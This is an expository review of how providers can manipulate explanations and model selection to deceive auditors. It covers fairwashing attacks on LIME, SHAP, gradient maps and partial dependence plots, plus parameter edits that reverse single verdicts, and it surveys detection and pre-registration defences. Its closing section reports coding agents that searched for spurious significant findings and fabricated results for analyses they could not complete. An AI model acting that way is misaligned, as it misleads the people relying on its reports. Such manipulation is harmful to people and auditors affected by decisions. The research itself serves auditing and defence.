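Zhou and Joachims used 4,937 COMPAS cases as the public record and tried to justify decisions in another 1,235. They compared four decision systems: the original COMPAS scores, a "racist" system that ranked people by race alone, an "oracle" that correctly identified who would reoffend, and a random one. With two facts per justification, the provider could defend 91% of the original decisions, 88% of the racist ones and 83% of the random ones. In 846 cases, or 68%, the provider had a usable justification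 for either verdict, so it could have defended any system's decision.

The second experiment assumed that everyone shared their decisions and justifications, which made contradictions visible. The researchers measured these with a score called sufficiency. For the reason given in one case, sufficiency is the share of all cases fitting that reason that received the same decision. The results below are for justifications limited to three facts and exclude cases that the provider could not defend.

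| Decision system | Share of cases with a usable reason | Sufficiency | Sufficiency if reasons may mention race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Racist | 88% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Oracle | 92% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is low for every system, including the oracle, which is always right. A few facts fit many different people, so short reasons contradict each other even when the decisions are good. The racist system scores only 0.05 below the oracle, and Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold to separate them.

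The last column shows a more useful comparison, in which an auditor wrote reasons that could mention race. Sufficiency jumped to 0.92 for the racist system and barely changed for the others. This system was an extreme case, and a model that gave race a small weight would presumably produce a much smaller jump. To make this comparison, the auditor needs only the facts of the cases and the decisions, not the provider's reasons.

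### Choosing among explanations that disagree

A provider may not need to build a false explanation if the standard explanation tools already disagree. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer debugging a model benefits from several explanations, because each may reveal a different fault. But a bank that has refused a customer has an interest in choosing the explanation that is hardest to contest.

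Besides switching methods, adjusting settings or rerunning a tool, a provider can sometimes exclude features from the explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that some counterfactual tools let the user list the features that may appear. A provider that leaves sex off the list will never get an explanation that mentions it, whether or not the model uses it.

The resulting statement can be true of the model and still harm the person who receives it. Goethals and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells favored applicants to change the loan amount slightly, but tells those it dislikes that they must raise their income by a large amount. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) had already warned, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, that explanations highlighting a few features give decision makers unchecked power over what to reveal.

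An auditor needs a standard for calling a choice of explanation dishonest. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first under the provider's own rule. For example, a bank might claim to prefer explanations that change the fewest features. If changing a woman's gender alone would have reversed the bank's decision, then telling her to earn more and work two more years is cherry-picking, because that explanation changes two features.

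The bank can get around this by choosing the rule after it has seen the candidate explanations. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. One candidate explanation changes two features, raising her income to €28,000 and changing her sex to male. Another changes three: an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. If the rule is to change as few features as possible, the bank gives the first explanation. If the rule is to minimise a common measure of distance that rescales each feature, it gives the second, which is slightly closer at 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are defensible, so the bank can choose the one that keeps sex out of the explanation.

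Hinns and colleagues then tested how much access an auditor would need to catch such a provider. With the full code and the stated ranking rule, the auditor can rerun the procedure and look for a better candidate. In one test on Adult Income, the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features but was secretly avoiding sex, relationship and marital status. The first ten explanations did not reveal this, but eight of the first 100 were worse than an available alternative, which would have exposed the provider.

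Random variation hides the choice from an auditor with less access. When the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, the same code can give many different results. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people, in which one run could change any feature and the other had to avoid the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better than the honest, unrestricted one by the usual measure of quality. Hinns and colleagues prove that if an auditor sees only the explanations, and any model and any explanation method might have been used, no procedure can rule out that the provider withheld a better candidate.

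They conclude that restricting the provider's choices is better than looking for signs of cherry-picking afterwards. Goethals and colleagues similarly want governments to decide which method applies in which situation, and providers to disclose their method and settings until then. If a bank has to register its method, settings, seeds and ranking rule before an application arrives, it can't fit them to that applicant. It could still try combinations on past applicants before registering one whose explanations rarely mention sex.

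## Changing a model to mislead explanation tools

A bank that must use a registered explanation tool with fixed settings cannot pick among explanations, but it can still alter its model so that the tool runs as designed and returns a misleading result. Researchers have altered models to get misleading results from LIME, SHAP, gradient maps, counterfactual explanations and partial dependence plots (which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature).

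Most of these attacks exploit the unrealistic records that explanation tools use to test a model. To measure what a feature contributes, a tool changes that feature's value in a record and measures how the score changes. The altered records are often unlike any real person, such as a 20-year-old who has held a driving licence for 40 years. Training and accuracy tests use real records, so they barely constrain how a model treats unrealistic ones. A provider can therefore change the model's behaviour on unrealistic records with little or no loss of accuracy.

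### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal in real data. Model g returns x1 and model h returns x2. Both give the record (0.7, 0.7) a score of 0.7, and they agree on every other real record, so comparing their scores on real data cannot distinguish them. But the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input, is (1, 0) for g and (0, 1) for h. A provider can therefore replace g with h to change the reported reason from x1 to x2 without changing any decision. LIME and SHAP have the same problem because they run the model on records such as (0.7, 0.2), for which g returns 0.7 and h returns 0.2.

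A third model, 1000·x1 − 999·x2, also returns 0.7 for (0.7, 0.7), and its gradient is (1000, −999). The data require only that the two numbers in the gradient add up to 1, because raising both inputs together has to raise the score by the same amount in every model.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version. Each record consists of D numbers, but real records lie on a surface with only d dimensions. (In the example above, D is 2 and d is 1.) For any model with bounded slopes and any explanation the provider wants to show, there is another model that gives the same output on every real record and whose gradient matches the desired explanation with a mean squared error of at most d/D, where the largest possible error is 1. This is because the data determine the model's slope only along the surface, and the provider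 can choose it freely in the remaining D − d directions. If images of 1,000 pixels vary in only 20 directions, the error is at most 0.02.

The theorem assumes that real records lie exactly on the smaller surface. Real data are noisier than that, so an altered model may disagree with the original on a few cases. Tables with a dozen columns also leave less freedom to alter the model than images do.

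A loan example from Anders and colleagues shows that a few input columns can be enough to mislead an explanation. A bank scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, which severely disadvantages women. It then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 40% of income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for everyone, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing it. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and an explanation based on them makes gender look trivial. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this version is crude. For an applicant with an income of 1 on the model's scale, income contributes 400.1 and tax −400, and anyone who adds these up will see that they nearly cancel.

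Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers whose explanation maps showed the number 42, whatever was in the picture. The maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the intended shape, where 1 means identical, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

### A remedy, and the question of the true reason

Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient onto the directions in which real records vary, which discards the part of an explanation that the data do not determine. In the two-input example, the only such direction is (1, 1). Projecting (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1000, −999) onto it gives (0.5, 0.5), so all three models get the same explanation. In the loan example, the original and altered models both get about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, so gender again ranks highest.

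The method has to estimate these directions around each record, either from similar records or by training another network. For CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images, training the other network took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Anders and colleagues describe this approach as computationally demanding and challenging for larger images. They also tried training models to mislead the projected explanations directly, with much less success.

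It is debatable whether (0.5, 0.5) is the true reason for a decision by g, which never reads x2. In a town so segregated that postcode and ethnicity determine each other, g could read only postcode and h only ethnicity, yet both treat every resident identically. Le Merrer and Trédan ask whether changing a forbidden feature alone can change the decision, and by that standard only h discriminates. The projected explanation can't show this difference because it describes how scores vary among real residents, while the ordinary gradient describes what the model reads. The data can't establish which feature "really" mattered, and the two models will make different decisions only when someone moves to a postcode unexpected for their ethnicity.

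An explanation tool has to test the model on unrealistic records to distinguish g from h, but those are the records on which a provider can most easily manipulate the model's behaviour. A tool that uses only realistic records is harder to mislead, but it can't separate the effects of features that always occur together.

Most of the altered models researchers have built cannot be defended by pointing to this ambiguity. In the loan example, gender varies independently of income, so the real decisions are enough to show that gender drives them.

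### Image maps, LIME and SHAP

In an early demonstration, *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019), researchers further trained three standard image networks, rewarding them both for classifying correctly and for producing the wrong explanation maps. They tried to make the maps highlight the edge of the picture, play down the areas that had mattered most, or shift the centre of the highlighted area. They targeted two gradient-related tools, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. In 17 of the 18 combinations of network, tool and goal, the change succeeded on more than half of 10,000 test images, by a threshold the researchers set themselves. Classification accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

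They also tried to swap the explanations for two objects, so that the map for "elephant" would highlight a fire engine in the same picture. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the swap worked on about 95% of test images for one network and on none for another.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the new maps were accurate, since the extra training could have changed how the networks recognised objects. For one network, they disturbed parts of the images and measured the effect on its predictions. The altered network was as sensitive as the original to the areas that the original maps highlighted. The areas highlighted in the new maps affected its predictions less than randomly chosen areas did, so the new maps were wrong. In another example, the original explanation of a network trained on the Adult Income data indicated that it relied on race and sex. After the alteration, the explanation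 hid both features, and accuracy was essentially the same.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, was harder to mislead than the other tools. Heo and colleagues could mislead it convincingly only by lowering the model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points (counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top five).

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) reports the full results of the experiment on COMPAS defendants mentioned earlier and of two others, one using data on violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities and the other using data on 1,000 German loan applicants. Each altered model combined a biased rule that used only race or gender, a harmless rule that used something else, and a detector that chose between them by guessing whether a record was real or came from an explanation tool. The table gives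 results for harmless rules that used a single feature.

| Dataset | LIME misled | Match with the biased rule | SHAP misled | Match with the biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

"Misled" means the tool no longer ranked race or gender first. "Match" is the share of real cases in which the altered model gave the same output as the biased rule. Misleading LIME did not lower the match, because LIME's artificial records are easy to recognise. SHAP builds its artificial records by replacing some of the values in a real record with typical ones. These look more realistic, so the detector sometimes mistook real records for artificial ones. As a result, a quarter of communities in the crime data got a different output from the one the biased rule would have given.

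SHAP also did better when the harmless rule combined two features. The attack then succeeded in 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. The contributions SHAP assigns to features must add up to the difference between a person's score and the average. Because no single feature accounted for that whole difference, SHAP still assigned some of it to race.

Models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, while those built to mislead SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor could therefore benefit from using a second tool that the provider doesn't expect. One drawback of registering an explanation method in advance is that anyone altering the model then knows which tool to mislead.

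### Counterfactuals and partial dependence plots

Many methods for finding counterfactual explanations start at the applicant's record and move step by step towards a nearby record that the model would approve. The search can stop at the first good result it reaches, even if a closer one exists, so its result depends on the starting point. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models to exploit this. When searches start from real records, the results are about equally far from the starting records for both groups, but a small secret change to the records of a favoured group leads to a much closer result. In one example, adding half a year to a man's age is enough.

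In the crime data, where the desirable outcome was a low-risk rating, the average distance between the actual record and the one suggested by a common method was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for others. With the secret change, the distance for the favoured communities was 1.8. Across four methods and two datasets, the secret change made the distance about two to twenty times shorter. The models' accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, and in some cases did not fall.

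The disguise wasn't always good. With one method, the average costs for the two groups were 49.6 and 42.6 even without the secret change, a gap that an auditor might well notice. An auditor could also rerun the method on the original records and compare the results with the letters applicants received. The letters to the favoured group would contain advice that the method doesn't produce from that group's real data.

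The attack worked better on the crime data, which had 99 usable features, than on the credit data, which had seven. This fits Anders and colleagues' result that extra dimensions give a manipulator more freedom. Slack and colleagues found that starting the search from a slightly randomised record reduced the advantage in one test to a factor of 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy dropped to 75%. Using fewer features or a smaller model also weakened the attack, although a model with a quarter of the parameters was much less accurate.

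A partial dependence plot describes a whole model instead of a single decision. To find the plot's value at age 20, the tool takes everyone in the dataset, sets their age to 20, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the predictions. It repeats this for every other age. A flat line suggests the model ignores age. Xin, Hooker and Huang point out in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) that US insurance regulators suggest such plots for reviewing the models behind insurance prices.

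The plot averages the model's predictions over plausible and implausible people, so a provider can change the predictions for implausible people to offset those for the rest. Suppose the model predicts 0.20 claims a year for plausible 20-year-olds, who make up 40% of the records at that age, and the insurer wants the plot to show 0.12. The predictions for the implausible records then have to average about 0.067, since 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.067 ≈ 0.12. If 80% of the records were plausible, the predictions for the others would have to average −0.20. A negative number of claims would be an obvious sign of tampering to anyone who looked at individual predictions.

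Xin and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 French car insurance records, where driver's age and years of holding a licence have a correlation of 0.92. They flattened the plots for driver's age and vehicle value while keeping most of the original predictions. They did the same for age and race in the COMPAS data, where the correlations with age were weaker. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of only 0.3 between each pair, the altered model kept 92% of its predictions on real records, while the plots hid the effect of an important feature and made an irrelevant one look important.

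The COMPAS manipulation became visible only when the plot included a separate curve for every person, not just the average. A summary showing the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots as evidence that a model does not discriminate, particularly when the provider and the reader have opposing interests.

### Detecting a model that treats probes differently

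A model that switches rules when it recognises an explanation tool should give odd answers to the tool's records. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for these odd answers by comparing each answer with the model's answers on similar real records. Each record gets a score of b/(a + b), where a is the typical distance to neighbours with the same answer and b is the typical distance to neighbours with a different one. If a is 3 and b is 1, the score is 0.25, which suggests the answer is out of place. The auditor then checks whether low scores are much more common among the tool's records than among real ones.

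They tested the method on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used. With a suitable threshold, it flagged every altered model and no unaltered ones. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because one unaltered model scored 0.11 and two altered ones scored 0.12. LIME's records are so unrealistic that even an unaltered model's answers to them look strange. An auditor with a new dataset would not know how to set the threshold this precisely, so the perfect result for LIME is weak evidence that the method would work in a real audit.

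A second procedure removes suspicious records and generates replacements until the tool has enough normal-looking ones. In the COMPAS test, it brought race back into the explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer also describe several earlier variants of LIME and SHAP that generate more realistic records from the start, though one needs an expert to write constraints by hand for each dataset. Their own tests used only the 2019 attack, and a provider that knew about the detector could try to make its model's answers look normal.

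Standard LIME and SHAP remain easy to mislead. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated this kind of attack in ten experiments. In nine, each tool ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of explanations. In the tenth, both tools still ranked the decoy first more often than the sensitive feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, treats the weakness as established and attributes it to the unrealistic records that LIME and SHAP use. It also covers attacks that change the input instead of the model, in which an almost invisible change to an image transforms the explanation map but hardly affects the prediction.

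Researchers continue to propose ways to defend or replace LIME and SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) attempts to defend both tools. *Rule of Thumb* introduces a method that correctly gave all the importance to the sensitive feature in a test where LIME and SHAP failed. However, that test used an attack aimed at the older tools, and an attack designed against the new method would be a much harder test.

Attacks have also improved. Comparing outcomes between groups is enough to expose the models that Slack and colleagues built in 2019. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) reports an attack that reduces the SHAP value of a protected feature to effectively zero and also moves standard fairness measures close to their ideal values, so an auditor who checked both would find nothing wrong. It calls for methods that verify a system's integrity instead. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*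 (2026) takes the milder view that manipulation limits what any post-hoc explanation can guarantee, but audits that use explanations can still be useful.

### How many decisions an auditor needs

An auditor could check whether the tool's explanations match the model's decisions without considering how the tool works. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much data this takes. It treats an explanation as a simple rule together with the region where the rule is supposed to hold. The explanation for Mr Smith, the refused borrower, might be that the bank refuses applicants who earn between 28,000 and 32,000 euros and have spent less than two years in their job. If the auditor finds 20 such applicants and the bank approved three of them, the explanation has a local error of 15%. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose local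 error exceeds some limit γ.

The difficulty is finding enough people in each region. To find 20 applicants who fit Smith's description, the auditor needs about 20,000 decisions if one applicant in 1,000 fits it, and about 20 million if one in a million does.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no cleverer way of combining the data avoids this problem in general. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region and ε the error that the auditor will tolerate in the estimate. For any auditing method, there are models and explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time unless the number of decisions exceeds

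c / (ε · λ^(1 − c′ε))

where c and c′ are constants. For small ε, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a method that succeeds with roughly 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²) decisions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so explanations with large regions are possible to audit. The constant in the proof of the lower bound is small, which means that the theorem is informative about how fast the requirement grows and much less so about the exact number of cases.

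The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population with d features in which, at certain points, an explanation that adds up weighted features either is wrong about at least a sixth of the people in its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1 − d) of the population. That limit is one person in 1.6 million with 14 features and about one in 69 trillion with 30. They designed the example to be difficult, and they accept that some rule-based explanations of data with few features have regions large enough to audit. Their framework does not cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region.

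They conclude that customers who pool their decisions and explanations can't verify them in complex cases, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. The auditor in the theorem receives randomly chosen cases. An auditor with black-box access could write 20 applications that fit Smith's region instead of waiting for 20 real ones. The applications would have to be realistic, though, because an altered model might treat unrealistic ones differently.

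Honest explanations can reduce the number of queries that other audits need. *XAudit* (2022) found a considerable average reduction in its experiments, but left incorrect explanations to future research. Even an explanation that matches every decision may name the wrong feature, as in the segregated town.

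## Choosing or editing a model to reach a wanted verdict

A provider that misleads explanation tools usually wants to keep its model's decisions. Someone who wants a different decision about one person, or a different estimate to show a court, can look for another model that gives it and is about as accurate. Such a model often exists because similarly accurate models can disagree about individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. For example, if two models each judge eight of ten past borrowers correctly but make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about four of the ten.

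*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduced two measures of such disagreement. Discrepancy is the share of predictions that change when one model replaces another. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one equally accurate model would give the opposite prediction. Ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to change a single verdict, because they need only one model that reverses it.

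Multiplicity also has good uses. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company that makes some effort to look can almost always find a model that is as accurate as its current one and discriminates less. Regulators therefore have reason to encourage such searches, and a bank's comparison of hundreds of models is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### Editing a model to change one decision

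Hard manipulation means editing a finished model's parameters. The edited model has to be nearly as accurate as a reference model, which is the best model an honest search produced. Chou and colleagues prove when an edit can change one person's score without changing anyone else's. Their theorem covers models whose last step multiplies features by weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Most flexible models work this way. In a neural network, the features are the values in the last hidden layer, and in a collection of decision trees, they record which end point, or leaf, a person reaches in each tree.

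Take three applicants with three features each, and add (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) to the model's weights.

| Applicant | Features | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Second | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |
| Third | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

Only the first applicant's score changes. If that applicant is Mr Smith, and the model uses the common logistic function to turn scores into probabilities, his probability rises from 0.43 to 0.67 and he gets the loan.

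The edit works because none of the three lists of features is a combination of the others. If a fourth applicant has features (1, 1, 1), which is half the sum of the other three lists, the fourth score is always half the sum of the other three scores. Any edit that raises Smith's score by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged therefore raises the fourth by 0.5. In general, the model needs at least as many adjustable weights as there are different applicants whose scores must stay the same. If two people have identical features, any edit changes their scores by the same amount.

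Chou and colleagues tested this on Adult Income, COMPAS, the German credit data and HELOC, a set of about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. They measured accuracy by the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0) and allowed a score at most 1% worse than the reference model's. They could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one, who was in Adult Income and did not meet the independence condition.

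Pushing a prediction to an extreme, 0.9 or 0.1, was harder in small datasets. It was possible for 99.9% of people in HELOC and Adult Income, 91% in COMPAS and 30% in the German data, which had only 200 people in the validation set. Suppose the reference Brier score is 0.17, so that the 1% tolerance is 0.0017. Raising a defaulter's predicted chance of repayment from 0.45 to 0.9 increases the squared error from 0.20 to 0.81. That adds 0.003 to an average over 200 people, which exceeds the tolerance, but only 0.0003 to an average over 2,000.

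A new applicant like Smith is easier to target than these experiments suggest. Nobody knows yet whether he will repay, so he isn't in the data that the bank uses to measure accuracy, and changing his score doesn't lower that measured accuracy. The edit may shift the scores of other new applicants, but a manipulator might not care.

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that an implausibly large model file could expose the manipulation. For COMPAS, they started from a model with 24,000 trees and 616,100 leaves, although the data contained only 2,164 groups of people that the model could distinguish.

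### Searching for a convenient model

Chou and colleagues tested soft manipulation, which means choosing a model instead of editing one, by training between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each dataset. They varied defensible choices such as the type of model, its settings, the treatment of missing values and the random seed. They then counted the people in the test data who would get the opposite decision from at least one nearly equally accurate model.

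| Dataset | Reversible, Brier score within 1% | Within 5% | Within 1%, with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 12.8% | 61.9% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 75.8% | 22.9% |
| Adult Income | 4.6% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 68.5% | 35.0% |

The extra checks covered how well the model ranked people, whether its probabilities matched actual rates, and, where the data recorded protected groups, differences in favourable decisions between them. These checks protected some people but left many exposed. Still, soft manipulation is much weaker than editing. At the 1% tolerance, more than 95% of people in Adult Income had decisions it could not reverse. Reversing different people's decisions may also require different models, so a bank that must use one model for everyone may be unable to make all these reversals at once.

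A study of a working prison tool seems more reassuring. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate scoring models using records from RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Two models picked at random agreed about a released prisoner 91% of the time, even though their weights differed considerably. Disagreements were concentrated near the threshold. Singh and Castillo conclude that having many accurate models does not necessarily mean severe disagreement.

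But all 78 models agreed on only about 70% of people. Whoever chose the model could have decided the verdict for the other 30%, a share within the range that Chou and colleagues found. Singh and Castillo weren't trying to reverse anyone's verdict, and their models were all of one simple type, so a deliberate search might change the verdict for more people.

One proposal is to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model in a pool produces. This prevents an official from picking a harsher model. The rule wrongly flagged 28% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for a typical single model of the same type, but it missed 31% of those who did, up from 17%. An official could abuse the rule to help a friend by adding models to the pool until one gave the friend a low score.

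### Reversing an estimate about wildfires

Chou and colleagues also manipulated an estimate of the kind that could appear in a lawsuit against a company over its carbon emissions. They used 17,910 days of California wildfires, on 380 of which a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. A model learns from these days and then predicts the risk on the same days in a simulated pre-industrial climate. The result is the fraction of attributable risk,

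1 − (average risk in the pre-industrial climate) / (risk observed today)

Today's risk of extreme growth is 380/17,910, or 2.12%. The reference model attributed 0.32 of that risk to climate change, so the risk without climate change would have been about 1.44%. Chou and colleagues searched among models within 1% of the reference Brier score and got fractions from −0.11 to 0.48. A negative fraction means that climate change made extreme growth less likely. By editing parameters, they got fractions as low as −15.3, which would make extreme growth about 16 times as likely without climate change as with it. No court should believe that, but a defendant could instead ask for a believable value, such as 0.05.

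With the extra checks, the fraction stayed above zero, though a search could still reduce it to 0.01. Accuracy tests do little to constrain these estimates because nobody has observed fires in the pre-industrial climate.

Lawsuits usually concern a single event, which gives even more freedom to choose a model by its result, and both sides could often find an accurate model that supported them. On 89% of the extreme days, some model within the tolerance reversed the sign of the effect. On 69%, some model put the fraction above 0.5, the level at which climate change counts as "more likely than not" responsible.

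### Choosing a model for its explanation

A provider can also search for a model that gives the explanation it wants. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with statistically significant results. The explanation is a genuine result for the chosen model, whereas in fairwashing with a surrogate it misrepresents the model. But the provider doesn't disclose that other good models gave different explanations.

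Sharma and colleagues trained an ordinary model on each of 23 public datasets, noted the feature that SHAP ranked first, and ran standard software for an hour to search for alternative models. In about a third of the datasets, the search found no model that was both more accurate and had this feature outside its top three. In about another third, nearly every more accurate model had the feature outside its top three. A search that aimed for the wanted explanation as well as accuracy succeeded on 15 datasets, taking under six minutes on 14 of them and 55 minutes on the German credit data.

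In a longer test on 92 important features, neither of two search methods found an acceptable model for 20 of them. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between these features and the rest to redundancy. When two features carry much the same information, a model can rely on either, so the credit can move from one to the other without loss of accuracy, which could not happen if all the features were independent.

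One proposed way to detect X-hacking is for an auditor to train many plausible models on the same data and plot their explanations. A reported explanation at the far edge of the plot would be suspicious, but it would not be proof, since an honest developer may also report such an explanation and the auditor's idea of a plausible model may differ from common practice. A provider could also avoid suspicion by choosing an explanation that is convenient but less extreme.

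Providers can similarly choose how they measure fairness. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes picking whichever fairness measure or list of sensitive attributes makes a model look acceptable.

### Signs of the practice in banking

Chou and colleagues say it may be impossible to know how often people do this, and Sharma and colleagues offer no real cases. Some evidence comes from banks, which use their own models to report how much risk they take.

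In January 2012 a JPMorgan Chase unit exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose, for four days in a row. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the unit switched to a new model on 30 January, and the reported risk fell by half. The bank later found that it had not implemented the new model properly and went back to the old one. A US Senate report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) adds that the unit adopted the model hurriedly, after its analysts had concluded that the old one overstated risk, and that the bank did not get the required approval from its regulator. The analysts may have believed their criticism of the old model, but the new one was faulty and therefore not an equally good alternative.

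Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied loan data from Germany, where rules let banks use their own risk models to determine how much capital they had to hold. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain from it underreported more. This makes innocent error less likely, although it doesn't show how each bank arrived at its figures.

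### Asking the data to settle a disagreement

If two accurate models disagree about Smith, an algorithm called Reconcile can bring their predictions closer together. It finds groups of people to whom one model gives noticeably higher probabilities than the other, compares both models' predictions with each group's past outcomes, and shifts the less accurate model's predictions for that group. It repeats this until the two models nearly agree.

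Chou and colleagues tested what happens when a manipulator picks one of the two models. For each person, they paired the reference model with the similarly accurate model that most strongly reversed its decision. After Reconcile, both models gave the manipulator's decision in 6.5% of cases on HELOC, 8.6% on Adult Income, 31% on COMPAS and 42% on the German data. When the second model was chosen at random, the figures were 1.1%, 1.3%, 7.5% and 20%.

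Part of this difference arises because many of the random partners agreed with the reference model from the start. Chou and colleagues kept them in the comparison because finding a model that disagrees is part of the manipulator's advantage, so their figures measure the combined effect of the search and Reconcile. On Adult Income, the two models still disagreed in 71% of the manipulated cases after Reconcile was applied. Reconcile also relies on the average outcomes of groups, so it can't establish which model is right about one unusual applicant.

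### What each level of disclosure reveals

Chou and colleagues worked out which manipulations an auditor could identify as they get more information, if the provider is vague but does not lie outright. Each row of the table adds to the one above.

| The auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed: "post-processing" can describe an edit | Missed: "model search" sounds routine |
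| Black-box access | Missed: answers to queries don't reveal edited parameters | Missed: the chosen model answers consistently |
| Training data and code | Caught: the code reveals the original model | Missed: the code reproduces the chosen model exactly |
| A search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught: the model must come from the plan |

None of the 54 laws, guidance documents and standards that they examined requires such a plan.

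The "caught" entries hold only if the auditor receives the real code and data and reruns the training. If the data are secret, a cryptographic proof of training could replace the rerun. Even then, someone who controls the data could alter them so that ordinary training produces the wanted model.

### Registering the search in advance

Suppose a bank trains 600 models and keeps number 347 because it rejects Smith's application. An auditor who gets the code and data for number 347 will get the same model and the same rejection by retraining it. Everything the bank handed over is genuine, but the auditor doesn't have the other 599 models or the bank's reason for choosing this one.

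Pre-registration means filing a dated plan before the work begins. If the bank's plan lists the models it will train, their random seeds and the rule for picking the winner, the auditor can run the whole search. If the rule picks number 112, which approves Smith, the bank has to explain why it used number 347. The rule has to pick a single model, because a plan that let the bank use any model within 1% of the best could leave it free to choose number 347.

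As with a registered explanation method, the bank could still run private trials on past applicants and then register a plan it knows will treat people like Smith harshly.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, tested a less demanding version on six PhD students in machine learning. The students filled in one form before training, covering the outcome, the data and the measures of success, and another before the final test, covering the finished model. Several had trouble committing in advance to choices such as how to fill in missing values. One registered a method, later decided that another was better, but kept to the original plan. Honest developers would sometimes end up with worse models for this reason, although the second form does let them report changes.

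The students also worried that the forms would take time and reduce creativity. One noted that a motivated researcher could depart from the plan without anyone noticing, and another that private data make it hard to check who used which records. Even if researchers followed them, the forms would not stop soft manipulation. Hofman and colleagues designed them to prevent misleading accuracy estimates, so a developer can still train any number of models before filling in the second form.

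Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration mainly for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, where it takes little effort. Companies constantly update the models they use on customers, and may even change which outcome they want to predict. For these models, Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions, so that a bank must defend its refusal of Smith with the model it used to refuse him and can't pick a new one after he complains. Dated versions don't show why the bank chose that model.

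### Searches by coding agents

A developer who gives the work to a coding agent may not know how much the agent searched for a result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. An analysis fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time.

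Instructions can change an AI agent's conclusions more than its estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two agents to pick, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. Their estimates changed little, but when one agent's plan contained no rule for reaching a verdict, it supported the hypothesis in at least 10 of 12 runs, compared with 2 of 9 under ordinary instructions. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), similar pressure led two agents to use numbers from the published paper to invent results for analyses they could not complete.

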